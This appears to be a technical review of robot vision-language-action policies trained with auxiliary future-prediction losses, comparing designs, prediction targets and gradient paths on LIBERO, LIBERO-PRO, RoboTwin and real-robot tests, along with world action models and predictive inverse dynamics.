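The future expert adds about 260 million trainable parameters and DINOv3 features of the current image. To measure their contribution, Ma and colleagues trained the same design without the prediction loss, and it scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Training it to output the features of the current frame gave 74.0%, and training it to predict future frames gave 76.2%, which is 4.4 points above the baseline. Of that gain, 1.8 points came without any prediction loss, 0.4 came from adding the current-frame target, and 2.2 came from predicting future frames instead.

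They did not run the current-frame control for alignment, so its gain might come from forecasting or simply from transferring DINOv3's features to the vision-language model. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Chen and colleagues found that reconstructing the current image helped small policies as much as predicting the next one.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, run the missing control on other networks. Their loss is also purely auxiliary. During training, a head uses the policy's features of the current frame to predict frozen features of future frames, and they delete the head afterward. They tested the loss on two policies, one built from the video generator Wan2.2 and the other from the image-editing model Ovis-U1. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO and on a fixed sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks.

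| Prediction target | Video: LIBERO | Video: LIBERO-Plus | Image editing: LIBERO | Image editing: LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 45.6 | 90.2 | 61.4 |
| Current frame, pretrained features | 95.8 | 44.6 | 94.6 | 69.7 |
| Future, pretrained features | 97.5 | 55.6 | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| Future, features from random weights | 97.7 | 58.6 | 95.6 | 72.5 |
| Future, compressed image | 98.2 | 64.5 | 95.8 | 76.4 |

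With the video model, the current-frame target did not improve the LIBERO-Plus score, while the future target with the same encoder added 10.0 points. With the image-editing model, the current frame added 8.3 points and the future frame added 18.6, so a little under half of the gain did not depend on predicting the future. Predicting both frames at the same total weight gave only 72.6%. Retention with the pretrained future target rose from 48% to 57% for the video model and from 68% to 83% for the image-editing model.

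These gains are far larger than the 2.3 points Ma and colleagues gained from alignment. One likely reason is that the policies without the loss were weaker than Ma's. When Yu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-2B, a newer vision-language model from the same family as Ma's, the policy already scored 77.0% without the loss and gained 4.1 points from it.

### Which features to predict

Ma and colleagues trained all four designs with each of six encoders supplying the target. DINOv3 and SigLIP mainly capture which objects are in an image. ImageVAE and WanVAE compress images or video while keeping enough detail to rebuild the pixels. VGGT estimates three-dimensional geometry, and V-JEPA 2.1 was trained to predict hidden parts of videos. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in percent. The baseline's rate was 71.8%.

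| Target | Alignment | Future query | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| SigLIP | 73.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| ImageVAE | 73.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| WanVAE | 72.4 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| VGGT | 73.4 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 70.7 |

All 24 combinations beat the baseline on ordinary LIBERO, but four fell below it on LIBERO-Plus, so success on familiar tasks is a poor guide to choosing a prediction target. DINOv3 and SigLIP were the only encoders that improved results on LIBERO-Plus in every design. Ma and colleagues think that features close to the pixels are more vulnerable to visual changes, and that geometric features contain too little information about the task.

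The choice of visual encoder hardly mattered for alignment, where scores spanned only 1.7 points and DINOv3 led SigLIP by 0.7 across three seeds. It mattered much more for the future expert and the external predictor, as V-JEPA 2.1 gave the best result with one and almost the worst with the other.

In those two designs, the encoder also supplies features of the current image, so changing it alters both the input and the target. Ma and colleagues separated these effects by using different encoders for the input and the target. With DINOv3 kept as the input encoder, switching the external predictor's target from DINOv3 to V-JEPA 2.1 lowered success from 74.6% to 71.1%, so the target accounted for most of the drop in success seen when both changed.

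The results of Yu and colleagues weaken the case that a good target must capture meaning. Their video policy did best when it predicted compressed images, the kind of target that did poorly for Ma and colleagues, and features from an encoder with random weights beat those from the pretrained one. A random encoder has learned nothing about objects, but it is frozen, so similar images still get similar features and the target still reflects how the scene changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that their video compressor worked well because it encodes several frames together and so captures motion. Other experiments change the target more drastically, for instance by shuffling it between examples.

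### Longer tasks, moving objects and fewer demonstrations

RoboTwin 2.0 simulates 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Ma and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes, then tested them in clean scenes and in scenes with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights. Success rates are in percent.

| Policy | Clean scenes | Long tasks in clean scenes | Random scenes | Retention |
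|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.3 | 30.7 | 12.7 | 24 |
| Alignment | 62.3 | 48.8 | 14.8 | 24 |
| Future query | 64.7 | 57.0 | 12.6 | 19 |
| Future expert | 62.6 | 52.9 | 14.0 | 22 |
| External predictor | 60.7 | 47.2 | 11.8 | 19 |

In these tests, future prediction improved the policies but did not make them more robust. All four designs raised success in clean scenes by 8 to 12 points, but almost none of that gain carried over to random scenes. Alignment kept retention roughly level, and the other three designs lowered it.

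Alignment helped most on long tasks, where it multiplied success by 1.59, compared with 1.16 on short tasks. Similar gains at each stage of a long task could explain this difference even if the policies did not plan further ahead. If a long task had about three stages and alignment improved each as much as it improved a short task, success would be multiplied by 1.16³, or about 1.56.

Predicting the future should be especially useful when objects move by themselves. On DOMINO, a benchmark in which the target slides across the table, the baseline succeeded 10.6% of the time. Alignment reached only 11.9%, while the future expert reached 15.5% and the external predictor 15.1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that features also used for other purposes have too little room to represent motion, and that a separate module avoids this problem.

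On LIBERO, alignment also needed enough demonstrations to help. It lowered success from 84.9% to 82.2% with a quarter of the data, but raised it from 94.0% to 95.3% with half. Luo likewise found no benefit from auxiliary losses with the fewest demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, however, alignment raised success by 1.1 points even with a quarter of the data.

The future query did much worse with a quarter of the data. Its success rate on LIBERO fell to 70.1%, and on the group of tasks that differ mainly in their goals it was 28.8%, compared with 77.6% for the baseline. Using 4 query tokens instead of 16 made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The action head takes these tokens as input, so a poorly trained forecast can directly worsen its actions.

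Ma and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran 40 trials per task. Average success was 45.0% for the baseline, 58.8% for alignment and 73.8% for the future expert. Alignment's gain came mostly from the two tasks with stationary objects, where the success rate rose from 61.3% to 81.3%. With moving tomatoes, the rate rose from 28.8% to 36.3%, or six more successes in 80 trials. These trials measured success on the trained tasks, so they provide little evidence about robustness to changed conditions.

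### Harm to a policy already trained on robots

Alignment failed most clearly with π0.5, a three-billion-parameter policy already trained on a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on RoboTwin with and without alignment, using three seeds. Alignment lowered mean success from 69.0% to 63.5% in clean scenes and from 46.6% to 40.8% in random ones.

A badly chosen weight does not explain this. The table gives success from single runs in clean scenes, with the loss at layer 12.

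| Weight λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 63.6% | 60.2% |

The policy performed worse as the weight on the prediction loss increased. Moving the loss to layer 6 or applying it at every layer reduced performance further. Ma and colleagues infer that the loss distorts visual features that π0.5 had already adapted for robot control. The future expert, which uses a separate network for its forecast, raised mean success to 71.4% in clean scenes and 49.9% in random ones.

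The explanation is plausible but untested, because π0.5 also differs from the Qwen policy in its image encoder, size and action head. Measuring the features before and after fine-tuning, or stopping the prediction gradient from reaching them, would test it more directly.

### Predictors that stay in the policy

Reported gains from prediction losses are larger for several other methods, but these keep part of the predictor at run time. In *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), the action head reads a set of future queries. Adding a loss that trains these queries to predict future features raised the same network's success from 91.7% to 97.3% on LIBERO and from 68.8% to 79.3% on LIBERO-Plus. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), the prediction loss added 1.1 points on LIBERO and 5.1 on LIBERO-Plus. Hiding the predicted states from the trained policy lowered its LIBERO success from 97.4% to 93.1%, so the policy was using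 its forecast while acting.

*FLARE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds future tokens to the action head. The loss trains these tokens to match features of a later observation, and they exchange information with the action tokens through attention. Adding the loss raised average success from 61.9% to 70.1% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and from 44.0% to 55.0% on 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid. Training the humanoid policy for twice as long without the loss gave only 44.1%. The prediction target also mattered, as general-purpose SigLIP2 features gave 49.6% on the humanoid tasks, while features from an encoder trained to predict robot actions gave 55.0%.

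FLARE can also learn from videos without recorded actions, which behaviour cloning cannot use. For objects the robot had never handled, Zheng and colleagues combined 150 videos of people with 10 robot demonstrations per object. The success rate reached 80%, roughly double that of a policy trained only on data with actions.

In *VLA-JEPA*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy to predict future features in 220,000 videos of people handling objects. Including these videos raised success only from 96.1% to 97.2% on LIBERO, but from 62.9% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. The score for unfamiliar starting positions rose by 11.4 points, whereas alignment on demonstrations alone had not improved it. The policy also reopened its gripper and tried again after a failed grasp. Sun and colleagues attribute this skill to the human videos because robot demonstrations rarely show it.

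This comparison measures the combined effect of the extra videos and the loss, because Sun and colleagues did not test the loss separately on the same data. The benefit also varied by test. Adding the human videos lowered average success from 78.4% to 65.2% for policies trained on real recordings and tested on a simulated Google robot.

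## Changing where the prediction loss enters and what it predicts

The four designs that Ma and colleagues compared differ both in where the network makes its prediction and in what the action head takes as input, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. Kim and colleagues tried to vary only where the prediction is made. They trained policies to predict future image features either from extra tokens added to the input or from the image tokens that the policy already uses to act. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered robot tasks, average success was 59.5% without prediction, 60.8% with prediction from extra tokens and 66.3% with prediction from image tokens.

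### Two places to predict from

A vision Transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, its token. Let v_i be the token for patch i of the current image. The prediction target comes from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights. It encodes the current image and the image h steps later, giving features y_t and y_{t+h}, and the target for patch i is the difference

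r_i = y_{t+h,i} − y_{t,i}.

Most of a scene stays still from one moment to the next, so a head predicting y_{t+h} could do well by copying the current features. Predicting the difference removes that shortcut, and the loss gives extra weight to patches that change a lot. No gradient flows through the target.

In the first arrangement, the engineer adds learned vectors, called special tokens, to the input sequence. Attention brings information from the image into these tokens, which the prediction head then takes as input. FLARE's future tokens are an example. In the second arrangement, the head predicts r_i directly from the processed token of patch i, much as in Ma's alignment design. Like Ma's predictors, neither head takes the robot's action as input.

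### Why only patch tokens have a direct gradient path

Each Transformer layer adds its output to its input. After all the layers, the vector z_i that the head reads is therefore

- with patch tokens: z_i = v_i + F_i(V, C)
- with special tokens: z_i = q_i + A_i(Q, V, C)

where V stands for all the patch tokens, Q for all the special tokens, q_i for special token i as it enters the network and C for the rest of the input, such as the instruction. F_i and A_i are whatever the layers add.

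Let ℓ_i be the error of forecast i and u_i = ∂ℓ_i/∂z_i its gradient at the head. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches patch j is

- with patch tokens: δ_ij u_i + (∂F_i/∂v_j)ᵀ u_i
- with special tokens: (∂A_i/∂v_j)ᵀ u_i

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With patch tokens, the first term carries the error about patch i straight back to patch i. With special tokens, the corresponding term goes to q_i, which contains nothing from the image. The error can reach the image only through attention.

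For example, if every special token in a single attention layer weighs all 64 patches equally, and we ignore the patches' effect on those weights, then z_i = q_i + (1/64) Σ_j W v_j. Every patch receives the same gradient, Wᵀu_i/64, regardless of which patch the forecast was about. An error in forecasting the gripper therefore changes the gripper's token and the back wall's token in the same way.

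The algebra shows that a direct path exists but not that it dominates, since the attention terms can reinforce or cancel it. Kim and colleagues therefore divided the image into 16 regions and measured how much of the gradient from a forecast about one region reached that region. In an untrained network, the share was 67% with patch tokens and 6%, the chance level, with special tokens. In trained robot policies, it was 69% with patch tokens and 14% with special tokens.

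### What an image encoder learns from prediction alone

The first experiment left out actions altogether. Kim and colleagues trained a small image encoder on 450 simulated LIBERO episodes to predict changes 24 steps ahead, with five seeds for each arrangement. To judge the forecasts, they trained a decoder that turns features back into pixels, using real frames only, and calculated

G = (MSE_copy − MSE_forecast) / (MSE_copy − MSE_true).

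Here MSE_copy is the pixel error from decoding the current features, and MSE_true is the error from decoding the true future features. G is 0 when a forecast is no better than a copy of the current features and 1 when it is as good as the true future features. Patch-token forecasts closed 45.0% of the gap between the two errors, and 56.4% on moving pixels, while special-token forecasts closed only 0.3% and 3.0%, respectively.

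Kim and colleagues next fitted linear probes to the frozen patch tokens, using clips in which the target object lay near its usual position, and tested them on clips in which it lay further out. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Readout at outlying positions | Predicting from patch tokens | Predicting from special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoming 24 actions (R²) | 0.612 | −0.031 |
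| Current object positions (R²) | 0.574 | 0.138 |
| Future displacement (R²) | 0.450 | 0.332 |
| Direction and distance to objects (R²) | 0.411 | 0.235 |
| Object identity (accuracy) | 30% | 18% |

The special tokens did not contain the missing information either. But an R² of zero is too low a baseline for the action probe, because even random features preserve much of an image. In a later test, an encoder that received no prediction gradient still gave an R² of 0.30. The upcoming action was therefore harder to decode after training with special tokens than from this barely trained encoder, although the special-token score varied widely between seeds.

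Part of the problem resembles the collapse that can occur when a model learns to predict its own features. The special-token encoder's features had only about 6 effective dimensions, compared with 36 for the patch-token encoder. Replacing the moving target with frozen features from a separately trained forecaster did not help, but using features from the pretrained encoder SigLIP did. Special-token forecasts then closed 37.8% of the gap, compared with 48.2% for patch tokens. When each special token also had a fixed positional offset from its patch, the two arrangements closed 48.6% and 48.9%, with action readouts of 0.41 and 0.45. Published policies with future tokens often predict pretrained features, so the first comparison probably exaggerates their disadvantage.

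### Adding a path and redirecting the gradient

If the special tokens do poorly because they lack a direct path, adding one should help. Kim and colleagues gave each special token a copy of the matching patch token, multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.05 the results depended on the seed. At γ = 0.2 the forecasts closed 40.3% of the gap and the action readout rose from −0.03 to 0.45, still below the 0.61 for patch tokens. They removed the added path after training, because it also gives the head a better input. The forecasts still closed 19.7% of the gap, so training had changed more than the head's access to the image.

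A second intervention changed the gradient but not the forward computation. Each special token had a fixed positional offset from one patch, and the image tokens had their own Transformer weights, so those weights could learn only from gradients passed back through attention. The experiment compared sending these gradients to the correct patches, blocking them before they reached the image tokens, and sending them to random patches.

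| Returned gradient | Gap closed | Position R² | Action R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 50.8% | 0.395 | 0.249 |
| Blocked | 42.9% | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| Shuffled | 14.5% | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Patch tokens, for reference | 34.5% | 0.502 | 0.690 |

Preserving the gradient rather than blocking it improved the forecast and the position readout, but not the action readout. The patch-token encoder's forecasts were less accurate, but its action readout was by far the best, so forecast quality is a poor guide to how useful the features are for control.

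The problem is smaller in ordinary networks than these results suggest, because special and image tokens share weights there. With shared weights, the action readout was 0.58 whether the returned gradient was preserved or blocked, since updates driven by the special tokens also change how the network processes the image. Shuffling still lowered the readout to 0.16.

The reverse test removed spatial detail from the patch-token gradient by averaging it within regions while keeping its overall size. With 16 regions, the action readout fell from 0.61 to 0.26, but the position readout fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. With four regions, both fell below 0.2. The spatial detail of the gradient therefore matters in this encoder, not just its strength.

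### What LIBERO-PRO tests

To see whether any of this affects behaviour, Kim and colleagues used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that makes five kinds of change to the standard LIBERO test. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard test rewards memorisation because it repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where objects start. Policies that scored high on it reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried on as usual when the instruction was "xxx".

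| Change | What differs | What a good policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Colour, texture or size | The same movement, with small adjustments |
| Position | Where objects start | The same task with a new movement |
| Instruction | Wording, with the same meaning | The same movement |
| Task | The target object or the goal | A different task |
| Environment | The surrounding scene | The same task in a new setting |

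In all five, the arm still carries out the movements the policy chooses, so LIBERO-PRO does not test robustness to actions being altered during execution. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects progressively farther, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

The released position test is harsher than a small shift because it swaps the starting region of a task object with that of another object, as *RageVLA* (2026) explains. The environment test moves each task to a living-room table, which leaves five of the ten long tasks unchanged because they already take place there. Small evaluation choices can also change results greatly. *RageVLA* cites a re-evaluation of one π0.5 policy in which success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when the instruction came from the task's definition file instead of its file name. Zhou and colleagues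 ran 50 trials per task, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) ran 20, and Kim and colleagues ran 10. Comparisons between policies in one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Results with a pretrained robot policy

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations with λ = 0.1 and a horizon of 16 steps. The basic special-token version used 16 tokens, each predicting the average change in one region. Two other versions used 256 tokens, one per patch. The positional offset between a special token and its patch varied with instruction length in the first and was fixed in the second. The table gives success in percent over three seeds, with standard deviations where the paper reports them for the altered tasks.

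| Policy | LIBERO | Instruction | Position | Object | Task | Environment | LIBERO-PRO mean | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 92.3 | 86.0 | 48.8 ± 5.9 | 72.3 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 59.5 ± 1.8 | 63.5 |
| 16 special tokens | 92.0 | 84.0 | 45.9 ± 3.2 | 79.1 | 43.2 | 51.7 | 60.8 ± 1.5 | 65.3 |
| 256 special tokens | 90.7 | 85.7 | 45.3 ± 3.3 | 76.6 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 65.8 |
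| 256 special tokens, fixed offset | 92.6 | 85.8 | 54.5 ± 2.4 | 80.3 | 44.3 | 52.4 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 67.8 |
| Patch tokens | 94.7 | 88.3 | 60.9 ± 1.0 | 77.6 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 69.6 |
| Patch tokens, shuffled futures | 92.2 | 85.0 | 42.8 ± 6.3 | 76.6 | 38.8 | 52.7 | 59.2 ± 1.6 | 63.5 |

Predicting from patch tokens raised the success rate with moved objects by 12.1 percentage points, the largest gain in any category. Success rose in all four task groups, but nearly half of the average gain came from one group, where the rate rose from 60.7% to 82.7%. Fixing the special tokens' offsets recovered more than half of the overall gain, as expected from the small encoder's results.

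Most of the patch-token policy's 6.8-point gain on LIBERO-PRO came from greater robustness. If the policy had lost the same proportion of its success as the baseline, its higher LIBERO score would have raised its LIBERO-PRO mean by 1.5 points, to about 61.0%. The other 5.3 points came from losing less success under the changes.

By contrast, π0.5 did worse on RoboTwin when Ma and colleagues attached a prediction loss to its image tokens. One possible reason is that the two studies used different prediction targets. Ma and colleagues took theirs from DINOv3, whereas Kim and colleagues used a slowly updated copy of the policy's own image encoder, which may disturb the pretrained features less. The benchmarks also differ, and neither study tests whether the target explains the different results.

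A replication on SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million parameters, gave the same ranking with smaller differences. LIBERO-PRO success was 19.7% without a forecast, 20.0% with special tokens and 22.7% with patch tokens. But all three versions failed almost every trial with moved objects, and about two-thirds of the gain came from trials with reworded instructions. The replication therefore supports the choice of patch tokens but provides little evidence for or against the spatial explanation for it.

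### What the shuffled futures rule out

In the shuffled control, the target for each image comes from another example in the batch. The head, the loss weight and the direct gradient path stay the same, and 70% of the gradient still reaches the matching region, but success was no higher than without a forecast. The gain therefore depends on the target matching the scene, and does not come simply from a second loss, a larger network during training or a direct path into the image tokens.

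Shuffling the target also breaks its connection to the current image, so this result does not show that the target has to lie in the future. To predict which patches will change, a network must first locate the arm and the object, and learning to do that might be enough. Kim and colleagues did not test this by training with a target from the current frame. The best evidence on whether the target should lie in the future comes from Yu and colleagues, whose two policies scored 10 to 11 points higher on LIBERO-Plus with future targets than with current-frame targets. In their video policy, the encoder that supplied the current-frame target could also mix in information from later frames, so that comparison may understate the value of predicting the future.

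Smaller changes to the target have had inconsistent effects. In *La-JEPA* (2026), adding future-feature prediction raised LIBERO-Plus success from 74.4% to 76.5% over three seeds. Predicting features from V-JEPA 2.1 gave 5,773 successes on that benchmark, compared with 5,173 for compressed images from the video generator Wan2.2, but the two targets tied on RoboTwin. Yu and colleagues' video policy, however, did best with compressed images. The starting weights also matter. When they trained that policy from random weights, predicting pretrained features gave 71.2% on LIBERO, while predicting features from a random encoder gave 84.4%. Whether a target works well may therefore depend on what the network can already represent.

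### The real-robot test

Kim and colleagues also trained five of the policies, leaving out the shuffled one, on 398 demonstrations with a real arm. The tasks were to pick an object from clutter, pick two objects in order, and open a pot, put an object inside and close it. They tested each policy three times in each of 28 matched setups, for 420 trials in all, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% intervals from resampling the setups.

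| Policy | Familiar conditions (7 setups) | Blurred camera (10) | New pot layouts (11) | Both changes together (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 71 (57–86) | 53 (33–73) | 39 (21–58) | 46 (32–60) |
| 16 special tokens | 86 (71–95) | 73 (50–90) | 33 (15–52) | 52 (37–68) |
| 256 special tokens | 76 (57–90) | 83 (67–100) | 30 (9–52) | 56 (38–73) |
| 256 special tokens, fixed offset | 81 (62–95) | 77 (50–100) | 42 (27–61) | 59 (43–75) |
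| Patch tokens | 95 (86–100) | 80 (63–97) | 64 (42–82) | 71 (57–84) |

Under the two changes together, the patch-token policy beat the baseline in 11 setups and never lost to it (p = 0.001). It beat the policy with 16 special tokens in 11 setups and lost to it in 2 (p = 0.022). It did not differ significantly from the policies with 256 special tokens. The intervals also omit variation between training runs, because each policy was trained only once.

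With the blurred camera, the policy without a forecast retained 75% of its success in familiar conditions, the policy with 16 special tokens retained 85%, and the policy with patch tokens retained 84%. The choice between special and patch tokens therefore made no visible difference to retention there. The two policies differed more on the pot layouts, but no policy was tested on the pot task in familiar conditions, so retention is unknown. The pot task also changed more than position, because the robot had to grasp a small, reflective knob on the lid. The patch-token policy's advantage appeared at that step. In eight of the setups, where each policy had 24 attempts, the patch-token policy got the lid off 22 times, the baseline 17 times and the policy with 16 special tokens 15 times.

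### Whether the policy uses what it encodes

At policy scale, the main evidence that a policy forms and uses an internal model of consequences is a correlation. Kim and colleagues studied 12 versions of π0.5, covering four kinds of training with three seeds each. They probed each version for how far objects would move in the next 16 steps. Versions with more accurate probes succeeded more often with moved objects (r = 0.82).

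The twelve policies are of only four kinds, so they are not independent observations, and the patch-token policies seem to account for much of the correlation. In the last layer, the average R² for displacement was 0.360 for the baseline, 0.428 with 16 special tokens and 0.419 with shuffled futures. Yet the baseline did best of the three when objects were moved. Kim and colleagues call their policy-scale evidence correlational and note that other prediction targets may require attaching the loss elsewhere.

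Probes decoded object position almost equally well from the patch-token policy and its shuffled version (R² of 0.545 and 0.539), but success with moved objects was 60.9% and 42.8%. This rules out better encoding of object position as the explanation for the difference. On the real robot, the additional information about future gripper width was strongest at 0.8 seconds, the training horizon, and no longer clear at 2.4 seconds. That looks more like one learned forecast than a general model of how the scene behaves.

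A policy's activations can also carry information about the future without any prediction loss. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, probed a policy trained only by behaviour cloning. Its activations predicted changes in the scene's features up to 30 steps ahead better than the raw image features did. This is not very surprising, because what happens next in a demonstration depends largely on what the expert is about to do, which the policy has learned to copy.

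A probe can even be accurate without tracking the quantity it was trained to estimate. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, fitted probes to estimate how far a drawer was open. On ordinary recordings, the average error was 4 to 6 mm. When they moved only the drawer, the probes' estimates changed by 15% to 18% of the distance it moved. In ordinary recordings, the drawer's position can be predicted almost exactly from the arm's posture, so a probe can use the posture instead of the drawer itself. The artificial scenes may also have been too different from the probes' training data. The same pattern did not appear with a loose mug.

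Information that a probe can read from a policy may have little influence on its actions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Probes could recover the new target from π0.5, but the arm went for the old one in 86.5% of trials and the new one in 13.0%. Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator and trained to predict video as well as actions, went for the old object in 98.3% of trials. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tried to change such information directly. A probe could read from π0.5 how much of a task remained (R² of 0.95), but shifting the activations to indicate more progress did not produce the actions of a later stage. They shifted them along only one direction in the first layer, so a different intervention might have worked.

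A more direct test is to erase the predicted information and see whether the action changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Fast-WAM in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, removing the information about future change that the robot's action and joint positions could not account for. This changed the action less than starting the policy from different random noise does. In the deeper layers, the gradients of the prediction and action losses pointed in almost unrelated directions, so training had stored information about the future where the action head barely used it.

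Wang and colleagues then added layers that pass this information to the action head. With these layers, the same erasure clearly changed the action, and training on future prediction raised LIBERO-Plus success by 15.6 points, compared with 5.2 without them. Kim and colleagues have not run an erasure test on their policies. If the patch-token policy uses its forecast, erasing the displacement information should remove much of its advantage when objects move.

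## World action models: removing the forecast, and comparing released systems

A world action model (WAM) is a robot policy that learns to predict both future video and actions, usually starting from a pretrained video generator. Many WAMs generate a short video of the future each time they act, then choose movements that fit it. Their success could come from training on video prediction, from having a forecast when acting, or from both.

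On familiar tasks, nearly all of the benefit comes from training the policy to predict. In unfamiliar scenes, policies that use a forecast have sometimes done far better, although the design of the action head also matters a great deal. Rankings of released systems can't show whether using a forecast helps, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

### Training on video without generating it

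*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one policy. All four start from the video generator Wan2.2-5B and add an action expert with about one billion parameters. Three minimise L_action + λ L_video, where both terms are flow-matching losses and L_video is computed on compressed future frames.

In the Fast-WAM version, the action expert can attend to the current frame but not to future ones. The future frames can attend to the current frame, so the video loss still trains the network's encoding of the current frame, though only through attention and shared weights. To act, the policy passes the current frame through the video network once and generates no future frames, so the video loss is purely auxiliary.

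Two other versions forecast video when acting. One generates video and actions together, and the other generates the video first and then chooses actions to match. The fourth version is Fast-WAM trained without the video loss. Success rates are in percent.

| Version | Forecast when acting | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Video and actions together | Yes | 98.5 | 90.6 |
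| Video first, then actions | Yes | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Fast-WAM without the video loss | No | 93.5 | 83.8 |

Removing the video loss lowered success by 4.1 points on LIBERO and 8.0 on RoboTwin, while adding a forecast changed it by about one point in either direction. The version without the video loss succeeded 10% of the time when folding towels with a real robot, far less often than the other three. The video-first version had the highest success rate of the four, but it took 810 milliseconds per decision, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM.

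The averages are similar, but the success rates differ widely on some tasks. When pressing a stapler in RoboTwin, Fast-WAM succeeded in about 94% of trials and the video-first version in 54%. When placing a can in a basket, the rates were 70% and 33%. Even the version without the video loss did better than the video-first version on these two tasks, so the forecasts may have led the action expert to produce worse actions. Across the other 48 tasks, the video-first version averaged about one percentage point higher than Fast-WAM.

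The version without the video loss still starts from Wan2.2's pretrained weights, so the comparison measures only the value of continuing to predict video while learning from robot demonstrations. It also provides little evidence about robustness. RoboTwin's test includes scenes with random clutter and lighting, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from such scenes, and every version did about as well in them as in clean scenes.

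### Whether the future video only shapes the network

Fang, Chen and Cai (2026) argue in *Privileged Foresight Distillation* that the future reveals corrections to the action, and that ordinary joint training passes on only some of them. They therefore consider it incomplete to read these results as regularisation alone, in which video prediction improves the network's features in general without adding information about particular actions.

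To transfer more, they run the same network twice on each training example. The student reads only the current frame, as in Fast-WAM, while the teacher can also read the recorded future. Both predict the direction in which to move a noisy action, and the difference between them is the residual

r = v_teacher − v_student.

A small adapter learns to predict r from the student's output, and the policy adds this correction when it acts. Training also pulls the student itself towards the teacher. No gradient flows through the teacher's output, and the policy generates no future video when acting.

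This raised the success rate from 96.95% to 98.10% on LIBERO and from 91.8% to 92.9% on RoboTwin. Neither of two controls on LIBERO showed a gain. Fine-tuning the same layers on the recorded actions alone gave 96.70%, and giving the teacher future frames from an unrelated recording gave 96.62%. The gain therefore depended on the future frames matching the scene, and extra training of the same layers did not explain it.

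The evidence that the adapter itself holds the missing correction is weaker. Training only the adapter gave 96.60%, slightly below the starting point, so the gain required changes to the main network. The adapter's only inputs are the student's proposed direction and the noise level, so it has no access to the image.

Under squared error, the best prediction from the current frame is the average of the best predictions given each possible future. For perfectly trained predictors, r therefore averages to zero given what the student can see, so the student can learn nothing from it. The gain must come from imperfect training. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's output is easier to learn from with limited data, because it has the same average as the recorded target but varies less. If so, the method improves how the current-frame policy is trained but does not replace seeing the future.

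The gain is also small. On LIBERO it was 23 more successes in 2,000 trials, and more than half of those came from one of the four task groups. Fang and colleagues measured the gain against their own reproduction of Fast-WAM, which scored lower than the 97.6% that Yuan and colleagues published. Against the published figure, the gain is 0.5 percentage points. Neither test included conditions missing from the training data.

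### Why a forecast can make the action easier to choose

Policies that generate a future state before choosing an action belong to a class called predictive inverse dynamics models. A state predictor forecasts a later state s′ from the current state s, and an inverse dynamics model chooses the action a that leads from s to s′. The policy therefore uses the prediction to choose its action, unlike a policy whose auxiliary prediction head is discarded after training. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) explains when this should help.

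Suppose an expert reaches a fork and goes left (a = −1) or right (a = +1) equally often. A cloned policy that minimises squared error outputs the average, 0, which leads into the wall between the paths and has an expected squared error of 1. An inverse dynamics model given the expert's next position can recover the action with zero error.

In general, if both predictors are optimal and the inverse model receives the true next state, its advantage in expected squared error is

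Δ = E_s[ Var_{s′|s}( E[a | s, s′] ) ].

This is the part of the variation in the expert's actions that knowing the future would explain. It cannot be negative, and in the fork example it equals 1.

When the policy acts, it has only a forecast, which may be wrong. For learned predictors the advantage becomes

Δ + δ + β,

where δ is the cloned policy's variance across training sets minus the inverse model's, and β is the same difference in squared bias. Forecast errors usually make β negative. The resulting bias-variance trade-off has a simple approximate form: the inverse model needs no more demonstrations than cloning as long as its additional squared bias does not exceed Δ. If knowing the future removes 0.10 of squared error and forecast mistakes add 0.04, the forecast is worth having. If they add 0.12, cloning can be the better choice.

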